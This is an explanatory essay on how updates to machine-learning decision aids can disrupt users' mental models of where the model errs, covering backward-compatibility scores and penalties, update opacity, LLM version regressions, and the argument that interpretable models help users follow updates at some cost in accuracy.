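# Interpretable models as a way to make AI updates understandable, and what they cost in accuracy

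## AI updates, users' mental models and interpretable models

Hospitals, banks and courts use machine-learning models to advise decision-makers, and developers update those models from time to time. For example, a doctor might use a model that predicts readmission to decide which patients should enter a costly outpatient programme after they leave hospital. The model is right for 95% of patients, and over some months the doctor learns where it fails and finds it dependable for the elderly. Then the hospital installs a new version that is right for 98% of patients but makes mistakes on elderly patients that the old one didn't. The doctor has no way of knowing this and goes on accepting its advice about them.

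An update that makes a model more accurate may still lower team performance, meaning the quality of the decisions a doctor makes with the model's advice. Joshua Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that experiments have found such drops. One proposed remedy is to use interpretable models, which developers restrict in form so that a person can see how the inputs produce the output. The doctor could then see what an update had changed and adjust. However, the restriction may reduce accuracy somewhat, and a doctor gains little from seeing a change without acting on it.

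### Why models change

Developers usually update a model because of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data they used to build it and the data it receives in use. For example, a hospital may adopt new record-keeping software that stores the same information in a different format. In one of Hatherley's examples, a celebrity falls ill with a rare condition, and people who would never have asked about it start coming to the clinic.

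Shift can make models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, less accurate. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 of the later patients, about 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than its performance on 2008–2010 patients implied.

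Change can also come within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from a widely used commercial sepsis model. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many. Dataset shift may explain the rise, but the hospitals had also cancelled elective operations, which left sicker patients on the wards. Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were correct.

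How often developers respond with an update varies a good deal. Hatherley distinguishes three regimes. Under conventional updating there is little systematic monitoring, and developers gather data and retrain the model when somebody notices a problem or when the opportunity arises. EuroSCORE, a model of the risks of heart surgery, is a case described by Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*: its second version appeared in 2012, some 13 years after the first. Dynamic updating adds constant monitoring, though each update remains a separate event. Under continuous updating, new data flow back into the model as a matter of routine, and the model keeps changing. (Jenkins and colleagues argue for something close to this last regime but call it "dynamic", so the labels need care.)

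Some clinical models are updated on a schedule. Developers revise QRISK, a British model of cardiovascular risk, every year, and Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023) give a similar example, the prostate cancer models at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Whether a yearly revision counts as conventional or dynamic depends on whether anyone monitors the model between revisions.

The regimes differ in how long users' experience of a model stays valid. Doctors had years to get to know the first EuroSCORE, whereas a continuously updated model may change again before its users have adjusted to the last change. Users' experience can also become outdated when a model is left unchanged. EuroSCORE quickly went out of date because patients' outcomes improved while its equation stayed the same.

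### Knowing when a model errs and knowing how it works

A mental model is a person's idea of how a system behaves. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, use the term broadly for a user's understanding of an AI system. Researchers who study people taking advice from models often use it more narrowly. For example, *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines a mental model as the user's understanding of what the system can and cannot do, including the boundaries of its errors.

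In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) formalize that last idea as an error boundary. The error boundary of a model *h* is a function that returns "true" for a case *x* if the model's output *h*(*x*) is correct and "false" if it is not. It differs from the decision boundary, which separates cases by the answer the model gives. The readmission model's decision boundary separates the patients it predicts will be readmitted from the rest, while its error boundary separates the patients it gets right from those it gets wrong.

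The doctor's mental model here is a guess at the AI's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Suppose the AI always errs on young patients with low blood pressure and never on anyone else. A doctor who has worked this out will override it for those patients and follow it for the rest. A doctor who guesses wrong will sometimes accept bad advice or reject good advice. The guess is based on what the doctor can observe, which may differ from the information the AI uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips medication when the electronic record does not show it.

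People can learn an error boundary from feedback alone. Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game in which an AI adviser called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and overriding Marvin earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players could not learn the task itself, only when to rely on Marvin. In one condition, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One player first decided to distrust small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, made another mistake on a red one, and then worked out that colour did not matter. Most of this player's wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

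By the end, the player knew what mistakes Marvin made but not how it reached a verdict. These are different kinds of belief, and Hoffman and colleagues list "How does it work?" and "What mistakes can it make?" as separate questions that an explanation might answer.

Understanding how a model works may not help users notice its mistakes. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant that sometimes offered ungrammatical suggestions, which the researchers had planted. One group watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other group's video also explained how it generated its suggestions. The second group answered more questions about the assistant's workings correctly, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The study was small, and a writing assistant is very different from a diagnostic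 model.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) separately measured users' beliefs about how a model behaves and about where it goes badly wrong, using an interpretable model that predicted bicycle rentals. In preliminary results from 42 people, participants correctly answered about 48% of the questions about the model's behavior, compared with 20% expected from guessing. They correctly answered about 33% of the questions about where it went badly wrong, compared with 17% from guessing.

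Users can see how an interpretable model computes its predictions, but they have to infer its errors by comparing that computation with what they know about the world. For example, a doctor who reads that the new version lowers the predicted risk for everyone over 80 can suspect that it will underestimate the risk for some of them, but she needs medical knowledge that the model does not contain.

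### Training, inference and update opacity

Hatherley describes three ways a model can be opaque, the first two borrowed from earlier philosophical work on neural networks. A model has training opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say how its parameters resulted from its training data. It has inference opacity when they cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has update opacity when they cannot say why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input.

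A doctor might act on a diagnosis from a diagnostic model and then, after the model is updated, get a different diagnosis for a second patient whose symptoms and history match the first patient's in every relevant respect. Two hospitals can also get different diagnoses for matching patients on the same day if each has retrained its own copy of the model on its own patients.

The doctor cannot assume that the newer version is better. Hatherley points out that adding training data sometimes lowers a model's accuracy, and that presenting the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. To judge whether the new diagnosis reflects an improvement or a fault, the doctor needs to know why the diagnosis changed, and an explanation of the new diagnosis alone is not enough to establish that.

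### Black boxes, post-hoc explanations and interpretable models

A deep neural network may contain millions of numerical parameters, and a doctor who inspected them would learn nothing about how it reaches a diagnosis. A black-box model is one like this, where a person cannot follow the route from input to output by inspection. The common way to make such a model easier to understand is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to account for the model's output. Many of these methods vary the inputs and record how the output changes. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of a medical image that most influenced the result. Post-hoc explanations are usually approximate and can mislead. Hatherley cites experiments in which they gave intuitively reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

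An interpretable model does not require a second method to explain it, because the model itself is the explanation. Several families of model are interpretable, at least when they are small.

A linear model multiplies each feature of a case by a fixed weight and adds the results. In a linear readmission model, each previous admission would raise the score by the same amount, whether it was the patient's first or tenth.

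A small decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether the patient is over 75 and, if so, whether they had another admission in the past year. Each path ends in a prediction, and anyone can see the reason for a prediction by retracing its path.

A rule list is a fixed sequence of if–then rules, and the first rule that fits the case decides the outcome. For example, if a patient with heart failure who lives alone fits the first rule, the remaining rules don't apply.

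Clinicians have long used point scores, which assign small whole numbers to features, perhaps two points for a recent emergency admission and one for being over 75. A clinician can add up the points at the bedside and look up the risk for the total.

Additive models are more flexible. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, give a general form for them, which in slightly simplified notation is:

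$$\hat{y} = g^{-1}\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)\Big)$$

Here β₀ is the intercept, a starting value that is the same for every case. Each *f<sub>j</sub>* is a shape function, a curve or table that gives one feature's contribution at each of its values. Each *f<sub>jk</sub>* gives the extra contribution of a particular pair of features in combination. The model adds up these terms and applies the inverse of the link function *g* to convert the sum to the scale of the prediction. When the prediction is a probability, *g* is commonly the log-odds, whose inverse converts any sum into a value between 0 and 1.

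As an example with invented numbers, suppose a readmission model has an intercept of −2.0, which on its own corresponds to a probability of about 12%. The patient is 82, and the curve for age adds 0.6. Two admissions in the past year add 0.9, and the pairwise term for age and admissions adds 0.1. The sum is −0.4 in log-odds, which converts to a probability of about 40%. The doctor can see how much of the rise came from the patient's age.

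A linear model is the special case in which every shape function is a straight line and there are no pairwise terms. The explainable boosting machine is at the flexible end. It builds its shape functions from many shallow decision trees and selects the pairs automatically. Côté and Côté stop at pairs because a term that combines three or more features is hard to draw and therefore hard to understand.

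Some of these models are easier to read than others. One demanding standard is simulatability, which Côté and Côté take from earlier work by Lipton. A model meets it if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and reproduce every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. A point score meets this standard easily. Most people would lose patience working through an explainable boosting machine with 30 features and dozens of pairwise terms, even though each of its curves is easy to read. A model's size matters as much as its form. No doctor could keep track of a decision tree with thousands of branches, even though it is still only a series of questions. Côté and Côté do not consider simulatability sufficient for insurance pricing, where they want to know the exact contribution of each term.

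## How a more accurate update can make a team's decisions worse

The readmission doctor runs into trouble because the new version is wrong about a few patients the old version was right about. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) calls such an update incompatible with the user's experience. The idea comes from software engineering, where a new version is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Similarly, a model update is compatible if users can still safely trust the advice they had learned to trust.

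### Compatible updates and the compatibility score

A shorter paper by the same team, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), defines compatibility for a single user first. Let *h*<sub>1</sub> be the old version and *h*<sub>2</sub> the new one. *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are the sets of cases on which each version gives the right advice, and *T* is the set of cases on which the user trusts the AI. The update is locally compatible with the user's mental model if every case in both *T* and *R*<sub>1</sub> is also in *R*<sub>2</sub>:

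$$T \cap R_1 \subseteq R_2$$

Under this definition, the new version must give the right advice wherever the old version did and the user trusts the AI. It can make new errors on cases where the user would have overridden the AI anyway. For example, if a doctor never follows the model's advice on young patients with low blood pressure, her decisions won't suffer if the new version is less accurate for those patients.

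A globally compatible update meets the same condition without *T*: the new version is right on every case the old version got right. It is therefore locally compatible with any user's mental model, which suits developers who have too many users to track what each one believes. Few real updates are likely to meet so strict a standard, so Bansal and colleagues also measure how close an update comes to it. The compatibility score is the fraction of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right:

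$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\text{number of cases both versions get right}}{\text{number of cases the old version gets right}}$$

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right on 85, including 72 of the original 80. The score is 72/80, or 0.90. The new version is more accurate overall because it corrects 13 of the old version's 20 errors, but 8 of its 15 errors are on cases the old version got right.

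An update with a high score can still be unsafe, because the score counts every case equally. When the readmission model's accuracy rises from 95% to 98%, the new model is wrong about only 2 patients in 100. Even if the old model was right about both, the score is 93/95, or about 0.98. But the update can do harm if both patients are elderly and the doctor has stopped checking the model's advice about elderly patients.

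### An update in the middle of a game

Bansal and colleagues tested whether incompatible updates make decisions worse, using the assembly-line game with the AI adviser Marvin. The game runs on CAJA, a platform they built for such experiments. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played 150 rounds. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and at round 75 the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time.

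Accepting correct advice again earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a player who always accepts its advice therefore earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object. Always overriding also earns nothing. To make money before the update, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

With these payoffs, an update in the worked example can lower a player's earnings, which the table gives per 100 objects. The incompatible update introduces 8 new errors, while the compatible one is equally accurate but introduces none.

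| What the player does | Before the update | After a compatible update | After an incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the old error boundary | 320 cents | 320 cents | 160 cents |
| Knows the current error boundary | 320 cents | 340 cents | 340 cents |
| Always accepts | 0 cents | 100 cents | 100 cents |

A player who already knew the old boundary can gain at most 20 cents from either update. Each new error the player accepts also costs 20 cents, the 16-cent penalty plus the 4 cents that correct advice would have earned, so one unnoticed new error in 100 objects cancels the whole benefit. The researchers set the penalty high to imitate high-stakes decisions, and a lower one would weaken the effect. If wrong advice cost only 4 cents, the player who relied on the old boundary would earn 256 cents after the incompatible update.

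Workers in the experiment got one of three equally accurate updates. For some, the error boundary stayed the same. Others got a compatible update that narrowed it, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares. The rest got an incompatible update that made Marvin wrong about objects it had previously judged correctly.

Compatible updates improved team performance. After the incompatible update, workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin. Their performance had risen and levelled off as they learned the first boundary. It fell at the update, then levelled off again as they learned the new one. Hatherley infers from such findings that performance eventually returns to its pre-update level. If so, the total harm depends on how often the model is updated, and users of a continuously updated model might never fully recover.

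A hospital differs from this game in ways that could make the harm larger or smaller. A doctor might notice that a recommendation looks odd, but the players had no expertise that would let them do so. However, they found out after every round whether they had decided correctly, whereas the readmission doctor may wait a month to learn whether a patient comes back. Overriding Marvin also always produced the right answer, while a doctor who overrides a recommendation can still be wrong. Finally, the game did not show how Marvin worked, and nobody told the players what the update had changed, so they had to discover the change through their own mistakes.

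### Errors that people can learn

Recovery should be quicker when the new error boundary is easy to learn. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues studied what makes a boundary easy to learn, using the same game without updates. They hired 25 workers for each condition and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, which may also have removed some honest but slow learners.

Workers earned more when a single description covered all of Marvin's errors, such as "red squares", than when it took two, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally earned less when each object had more visible features, since there were more possible patterns. For a fixed number of visible features, they did better when the description of the errors named more features. The researchers attribute this to the errors being more specific.

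Random errors made learning harder. When Marvin was wrong on only 85% or 70% of the objects inside the boundary but never wrong outside it, the share of workers who chose the best action still rose over time. But when Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects inside the boundary and 15% of those outside, the share stayed close to half. Accepting advice outside the boundary now earned only about 1 cent on average instead of 4, which may partly explain this, since workers had less to gain from learning where to trust Marvin.

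Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers choose models whose errors are simple and predictable, even if they are slightly less accurate. They add that simplicity and predictability may conflict, because a simpler error boundary may also be more random.

An interpretable model can still have a complex error boundary. A linear readmission model is easy to read, but it will make errors wherever the true risks depart from a linear pattern, and the patients affected may have no obvious feature in common.

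### Retraining interpretable models

The game used error boundaries the researchers made up. To see how compatible ordinary updates are, Bansal and colleagues trained models on three real datasets. The models predicted whether a convicted person would commit another crime, whether a borrower would fail to repay, and whether a patient would die in hospital. For each dataset, the researchers trained an old version on 200 examples and a new version on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

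They did this with logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network). Logistic regression, a standard example of an interpretable model, is a linear model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For the mortality model, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

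| Model | Prediction | Old AUC | New AUC | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit default | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit default | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Death in hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

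Every update improved the AUC but also introduced many new errors. An interpretable model had the lowest compatibility score. On the mortality data, the new logistic regression was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right, compared with 24% for the neural network. Logistic regression was more compatible than the network on the other two datasets, so neither kind of model was consistently better. This is unsurprising, because standard training does not take the previous version into account, whatever the type of model. Interpretability may help a user see that an update has changed something, but it does not prevent the change.

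The 0.40 probably overstates what a hospital would see, because a routine update seldom multiplies the training data by 25. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023) point out in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* that the score also depends on the cut-off above which the model counts as predicting death. In their example, both versions rank every patient perfectly, yet the score can be 1/2, 3/4 or 1 depending on the new version's cut-off.

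Their alternative looks at pairs of patients, one who died and one who survived. Of the pairs that the old version ranked correctly, it gives the fraction that the new version also ranks correctly. They prove that this fraction cannot fall below

$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{old}} + \text{AUC}_{\text{new}} - 1}{\text{AUC}_{\text{old}}}$$

provided that both versions rank better than chance and the new one is at least as good as the old. For a pair of models with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.77, the minimum is about 0.66. The two scores measure different things, but this suggests that cut-offs account for part of the very low figure. A doctor who works down a list of patients from highest to lowest risk would be less affected than the 0.40 implies. For a doctor who responds to alerts, the cut-off matters, because it decides which patients set off an alert.

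### Penalizing new errors

Developers can make an update more compatible by changing how they train it. Training normally minimizes a loss *L*, which is larger the less probability the model gives to the correct answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c \cdot \mathbb{1}\big(h_1(x) = y\big) \cdot L(x, y, h_2)$$

Here *y* is the correct answer, the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the old version got the case right and 0 otherwise, and the developer chooses the weight λ<sub>c</sub>. Suppose the new version gives the correct answer a probability of 20%. The ordinary logarithmic loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. With λ<sub>c</sub> set to 1, the loss stays at 1.6 if the old version also got the case wrong but doubles to 3.2 if the old version got it right. Training therefore penalizes new errors more heavily than errors the old version also made.

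The researchers also tried two penalties that pushed the new version to imitate the old version's probabilities, one on all cases and the other only on cases the old version had got right. Both performed worse than the penalty on new errors. The old version had learned from only 200 examples, and its probabilities were not worth copying closely.

A developer can retrain with different values of λ<sub>c</sub> and plot each model's AUC against its compatibility score. For logistic regression on the three datasets, the curve was fairly flat over its first half, so the developer could gain some compatibility with little loss of AUC. Beyond that, further compatibility lowered AUC more. Ötles and colleagues built a similar penalty for their rank-based score and tested it on mortality predictions with logistic regression. The penalty raised the score by a small amount, 0.019, without significantly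 lowering the AUC.

Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a summary by two of Bansal's co-authors, suggests that when compatibility reduces accuracy too much, developers will need to explain to users how the model has changed. According to the research paper itself, this probably won't often be possible.

The penalty may not improve people's decisions. The game players never worked with models trained this way, and the retraining experiments involved no users. The old and new versions also learned from the same dataset, whereas developers often update a model because the world has changed. Ötles and colleagues expect compatibility to be lower then, because the two versions have learned different relationships.

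The penalty also treats all new errors alike, although each user encounters only some of them. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) imagine a doctor who specializes in moles on the face. An update raises a skin cancer model's overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers its accuracy on faces to 60%. They propose giving extra weight in training to the kinds of cases a particular user sees, and test this with regression trees, which are decision trees that predict numbers.

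Their method of personalizing updates improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average, but the benefit was uneven. Of ten students in one dataset, one saw an improvement of over 300%, while three did slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty. The "users" were the students whose answers the model predicted, and nobody was taking its advice. In a hospital, personalized updates could also give two doctors different predictions for the same patient.

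### Updates to language models

Newer studies have found the same pattern in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong, which is 1 minus the compatibility score. In five updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, the new versions still got some questions wrong that the old versions had answered correctly. On a set of 164 programming problems, the old versions had solved 43 to 125, and each new version failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

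It would help if the losses were confined to questions the old version was already unsure about. Sheng and Lu found that this was roughly true for one set of multiple-choice questions, but on the programming problems the old version's confidence predicted which answers would be lost little better than chance. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version, but only one of the three cases they describe showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

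The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of the earlier model's correct judgements with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Going back to an older version can also lose correct judgements. Switching from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of them, while switching from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 lost 21.8%.

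Users may also rely on behaviour they never asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3 against lists of requirements, some stated in the prompt and some not. After the updates, 22.9% of results got worse, and large drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A user who had always got such text without asking would have had no reason to request it in the prompt.

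These three studies compared outputs and did not observe anyone making decisions. Chat logs give some idea of how people react to a new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) follows 246 people who used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. By their last sessions with GPT-3.5, they were phrasing their requests much the same way each time. With GPT-4, their phrasing shifted about as much as a typical newcomer's varies, which suggests that they had started exploring again. But they had chosen to switch and knew they were using a different model. A doctor whose hospital replaces a model overnight may have no such cue to explore. The logs also do not show whether anyone's decisions got better or worse.

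Other evidence suggests that people can be slow to revise what they believe about an AI. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each answer, participants learned whether the AI had been correct and then estimated how likely it was to be correct in future. The estimate stayed the same in 67.3% of cases, and was more likely to change when the result was further from what the person had expected. Some people may have changed their minds slightly without adjusting the number, and the AI was not updated during the experiment. Still, a doctor who reacted this way after an update could meet several new errors before becoming more cautious.

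Users may even keep trusting a model that has got worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which people often did so after an update, and Hatherley suggests that some users will assume the latest version is the best. *Assessing Policy Updates* also cites a finding that just telling users about an update can help restore their trust after failures. But a doctor who knows only that the model has changed does not know which patients to check.

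## The argument that interpretable models let users follow updates

If the doctor could read both versions of the readmission model, she could look for what had changed instead of discovering it through her own mistakes. Hatherley favours interpretable models partly for this reason. In outline, the argument is:

1. Updates produce disagreements between versions.
2. The newer version is sometimes the wrong one, so users have to decide which to believe.
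3. Users who cannot see why the output changed will find this hard to decide, and their mental models will stay out of date for longer.
4. Users can see how an interpretable model reaches its outputs, so they can see why a new version's output differs from the old one's.
5. The resulting gain in team performance may be worth more than any accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model.

Hatherley concludes that interpretable models may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions until someone finds a better remedy. Experiments such as the Marvin game support the idea that updates disrupt users' mental models, but Hatherley cites none that test the prediction that opacity slows users' recovery.

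### The reconciliation problem

Doctors already face what philosophers call the reconciliation problem. Suppose a specialist decides that a patient needs one treatment, and a neural network recommends another. If a colleague disagreed, the specialist could ask for reasons and check them for mistakes. She can't question the network, so she doesn't know how much its recommendation should lower her confidence in her own judgement.

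If the specialist had come to accept that the network recommended surgery for such patients, and an updated version recommends drugs, she must also reconcile the new recommendation with the old one, as well as with her own judgment. Hatherley worries that users in this position will defer to the system out of mental exhaustion.

In practice, the specialist may not realize that the versions disagree. The hospital has usually removed the old one, so she sees a single recommendation and would have to remember a similar patient from before the update to notice a difference. An interpretable model can help her understand a change only if she has a reason to look for one.

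### Other remedies

Hatherley considers six alternatives to interpretable models and finds problems with all of them.

Post-hoc explanations describe only the current version of a model. A hospital could keep the old version and, for example, compare the two versions' saliency maps for the same image. However, each map is an approximation, so a difference between them might come from the explanation method rather than the update.

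Post-hoc explanations can still be useful. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions on chest X-rays when they also saw saliency maps. Experts who saw explanations were more likely to follow correct advice and overrule wrong advice. In another study the paper cites, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if the input were different. Neither study tested what happens after an update.

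Developers can also publish a report on the model, such as a model card, a short document that gives test results for different groups of people, like age groups or skin types. Developers often don't revise these cards when they update the model. Even a card that compares two versions is usually too general to help with a particular patient.

Performance validation means rigorously testing whether the new version is better overall. But a version that passes can still lead to worse decisions, as the readmission example shows.

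The remaining alternatives deal with updates more directly. One is the bi-factual explanation, an idea Hatherley takes from the computer scientist Tim Miller. It compares two things that happened, such as one patient's diagnosis from the old version and a similar patient's different diagnosis from the new version. Many other explanations compare what happened with something that didn't, as when a bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved her loan if she had earned £45,000. After an update, a doctor needs to compare the two diagnoses, but researchers have done little to develop bi-factual explanations. Hatherley expects them to be approximate, like other post-hoc explanations, and to give busy users more to think about.

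Developers could instead issue an update card with each new version, describing changes in its accuracy, training data, biases and error boundary. This would be impractical for a model that changed every other day. Hatherley also objects that a card describes a model's general characteristics, not how its reasoning has changed. But if a card warned that the new version is less reliable for patients over 75, the readmission doctor would know which patients' predictions to check. She still wouldn't know why the model makes those errors, so the update would remain opaque by Hatherley's definition, but it would do much less harm. The developer would first have to find the problem by testing the model separately on elderly patients.

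Finally, developers can make updates more compatible with the old version, so that there are fewer changes to explain. Bansal and colleagues found that this reduces accuracy if developers take it far enough. Developers also need to know which of the old version's answers were correct. Doctors have no universally agreed definition of sepsis or test for it, so a sepsis model's compatibility score is hard to measure reliably.

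### Babic and Cohen's case against explaining black boxes

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, make a more general case for interpretable models over post-hoc explanations. They imagine a law school that selects applicants by undergraduate grade average and score on the LSAT, an admission test. On invented data for 150 students, their linear model misclassified 9 students and their small neural network misclassified 6.

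If the school used the linear model, it could publish the formula, and a rejected applicant could work out what score she would need next year. The neural network is harder to describe because it passes her grades and test score through more than a dozen intermediate units. Its boundary between acceptance and rejection is a curve on a chart of grades against test scores.

LIME, a popular post-hoc method, approximates such a curve with a straight line near a particular applicant. In the example, a line that fits well around an LSAT score of 165 is badly wrong at 175, where it gives a required grade average of about 3.0 but the network requires at least 3.4. LIME can avoid this by fitting a new line for each applicant, but then two applicants may find that their explanations contradict each other.

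Babic and Cohen liken this to a court clerk who looks for a pattern in a morning's parole decisions. The clerk notices that everyone the judge released had earned a high school equivalency diploma, and tells a prisoner who was refused parole that lacking one was the reason. The prisoner might then work toward the diploma, although the judge may never have considered it.

Babic and Cohen mention updates only briefly. They note that a school that updated the neural network would find it hard to know how the relative importance of grades and test scores had changed. With the linear model, the school could print the old and new weights side by side. Like the readmission doctor, an applicant preparing to reapply may find that what she learned about the old version no longer holds.

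They do not want the law to require interpretable models everywhere, partly because these are sometimes less accurate. They tentatively suggest that a ban on opaque models may be appropriate where democratic freedoms or fair procedures are at stake. They acknowledge that simple rules are harder to construct when there are many inputs, and an applicant could do little with a formula that required 10,000 facts about her.

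### What users cannot learn by reading the model

The law school's linear model is about as easy to understand as a model can be. An admissions officer who memorized its formula would know its decision boundary, but would not know its error boundary and so could not tell which 9 students it misclassified. Babic and Cohen suppose that some good students do badly because they are ill on the day of the test, and the formula contains no information about illness.

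Users may also see what an update changed without learning why. Suppose the readmission model is additive, and an update lowers its age curve by 0.4 for patients over 80. The predicted risk for the 82-year-old in the earlier example then falls from about 40% to 31%. The doctor can compare the curves and see exactly where the difference comes from, so the update is no longer opaque in Hatherley's sense.

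However, she can't tell from the curves whether the new prediction is better. The hospital may have started visiting elderly patients at home after they leave, so that fewer need to return, or its new record-keeping software may miss patients who are readmitted elsewhere. The curve would fall in either case, but the doctor should trust the lower figure only in the first. To find out which happened, she needs to know where the training data came from or wait to see what happens to her patients. Comparing the curves at least gives her a specific question to ask, which a black box would not.

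How much a user learns also depends on the user. Babic and Cohen call a model interpretable if an ordinary person can understand how each input contributes to the prediction, though they accept that this depends on the person's expertise. Some researchers count logistic regression as interpretable, but its weights apply to log-odds, which many people do not understand.

People's ability to interpret a model may also change over time. Delacroix (2022) argues in *Diachronic interpretability and machine learning systems* that social change can make a system less interpretable in five or ten years than it is today, because interpretation requires a capable interpreter as well as a suitable model. She also warns that efforts to make a model transparent can distract people from the possibility that what the model learned will be useless for next year's population.

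Bansal and colleagues' doubts about explaining updates also apply to interpretable models. The change in the error boundary may be too complicated to describe. Developers also need a good way to present it, and users need time to relearn the model after each update. An additive model's curves give developers a way to show the change, but retraining a model with 30 curves may change all of them slightly, and few doctors would have time to study them every month.

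### Accuracy and the frequency of updates

Critics of interpretable models object that a less accurate model may lead to worse outcomes for patients. Hatherley associates this objection with the philosopher Alex John London, who prioritizes accuracy over explainability. Hatherley replies that interpretable models often seem to be as accurate as black boxes, and that a more accurate model does not guarantee better decisions. Only experiments can settle whether interpretability is worth a loss of accuracy.

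Suppose, using invented numbers, that an interpretable model leads to one more wrong decision per 100 than the best black box. After each update, the doctor makes 4 extra wrong decisions per 100 until she adjusts. She needs 200 decisions to adjust to the black box but only 100 to adjust to the interpretable model, so being able to read the model prevents 4 wrong decisions per update.

If the hospital updates the model every 1,000 decisions, the interpretable model's lower accuracy leads to 10 more wrong decisions between updates, and the black box is the better choice. If it updates every 300 decisions, the lower accuracy leads to only 3 more, and the interpretable model is better. The argument for interpretable models is therefore stronger when updates are frequent. But frequent updates also give the doctor less time to study each change, so she may not adjust as quickly as the example assumes.

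### Trusting a model without understanding it

According to computational reliabilism, a person can be justified in believing a model's output without understanding how the model works, as long as the model is reliable. Supporters look for evidence of reliability in the model's technical design and performance, its use of established science, and its acceptance by scientific and other communities. On this view, doctors should defer to a model that is more reliable than they are when they disagree with it. An update would then pose no special problem if the new version was also more reliable than the doctors.

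Hatherley replies that it is often unclear whether the doctor or the model is more reliable. The answer may differ for the whole population, the local community and patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison. For instance, after the readmission update, the model is more reliable overall but makes new errors on elderly patients.

A reliabilist could respond by measuring reliability separately for each group and telling doctors when it changes. This would require something like an update card, but not an interpretable model. And if a model outperformed the doctor on every kind of patient she could distinguish, she should accept its advice even if her mental model of it was out of date.

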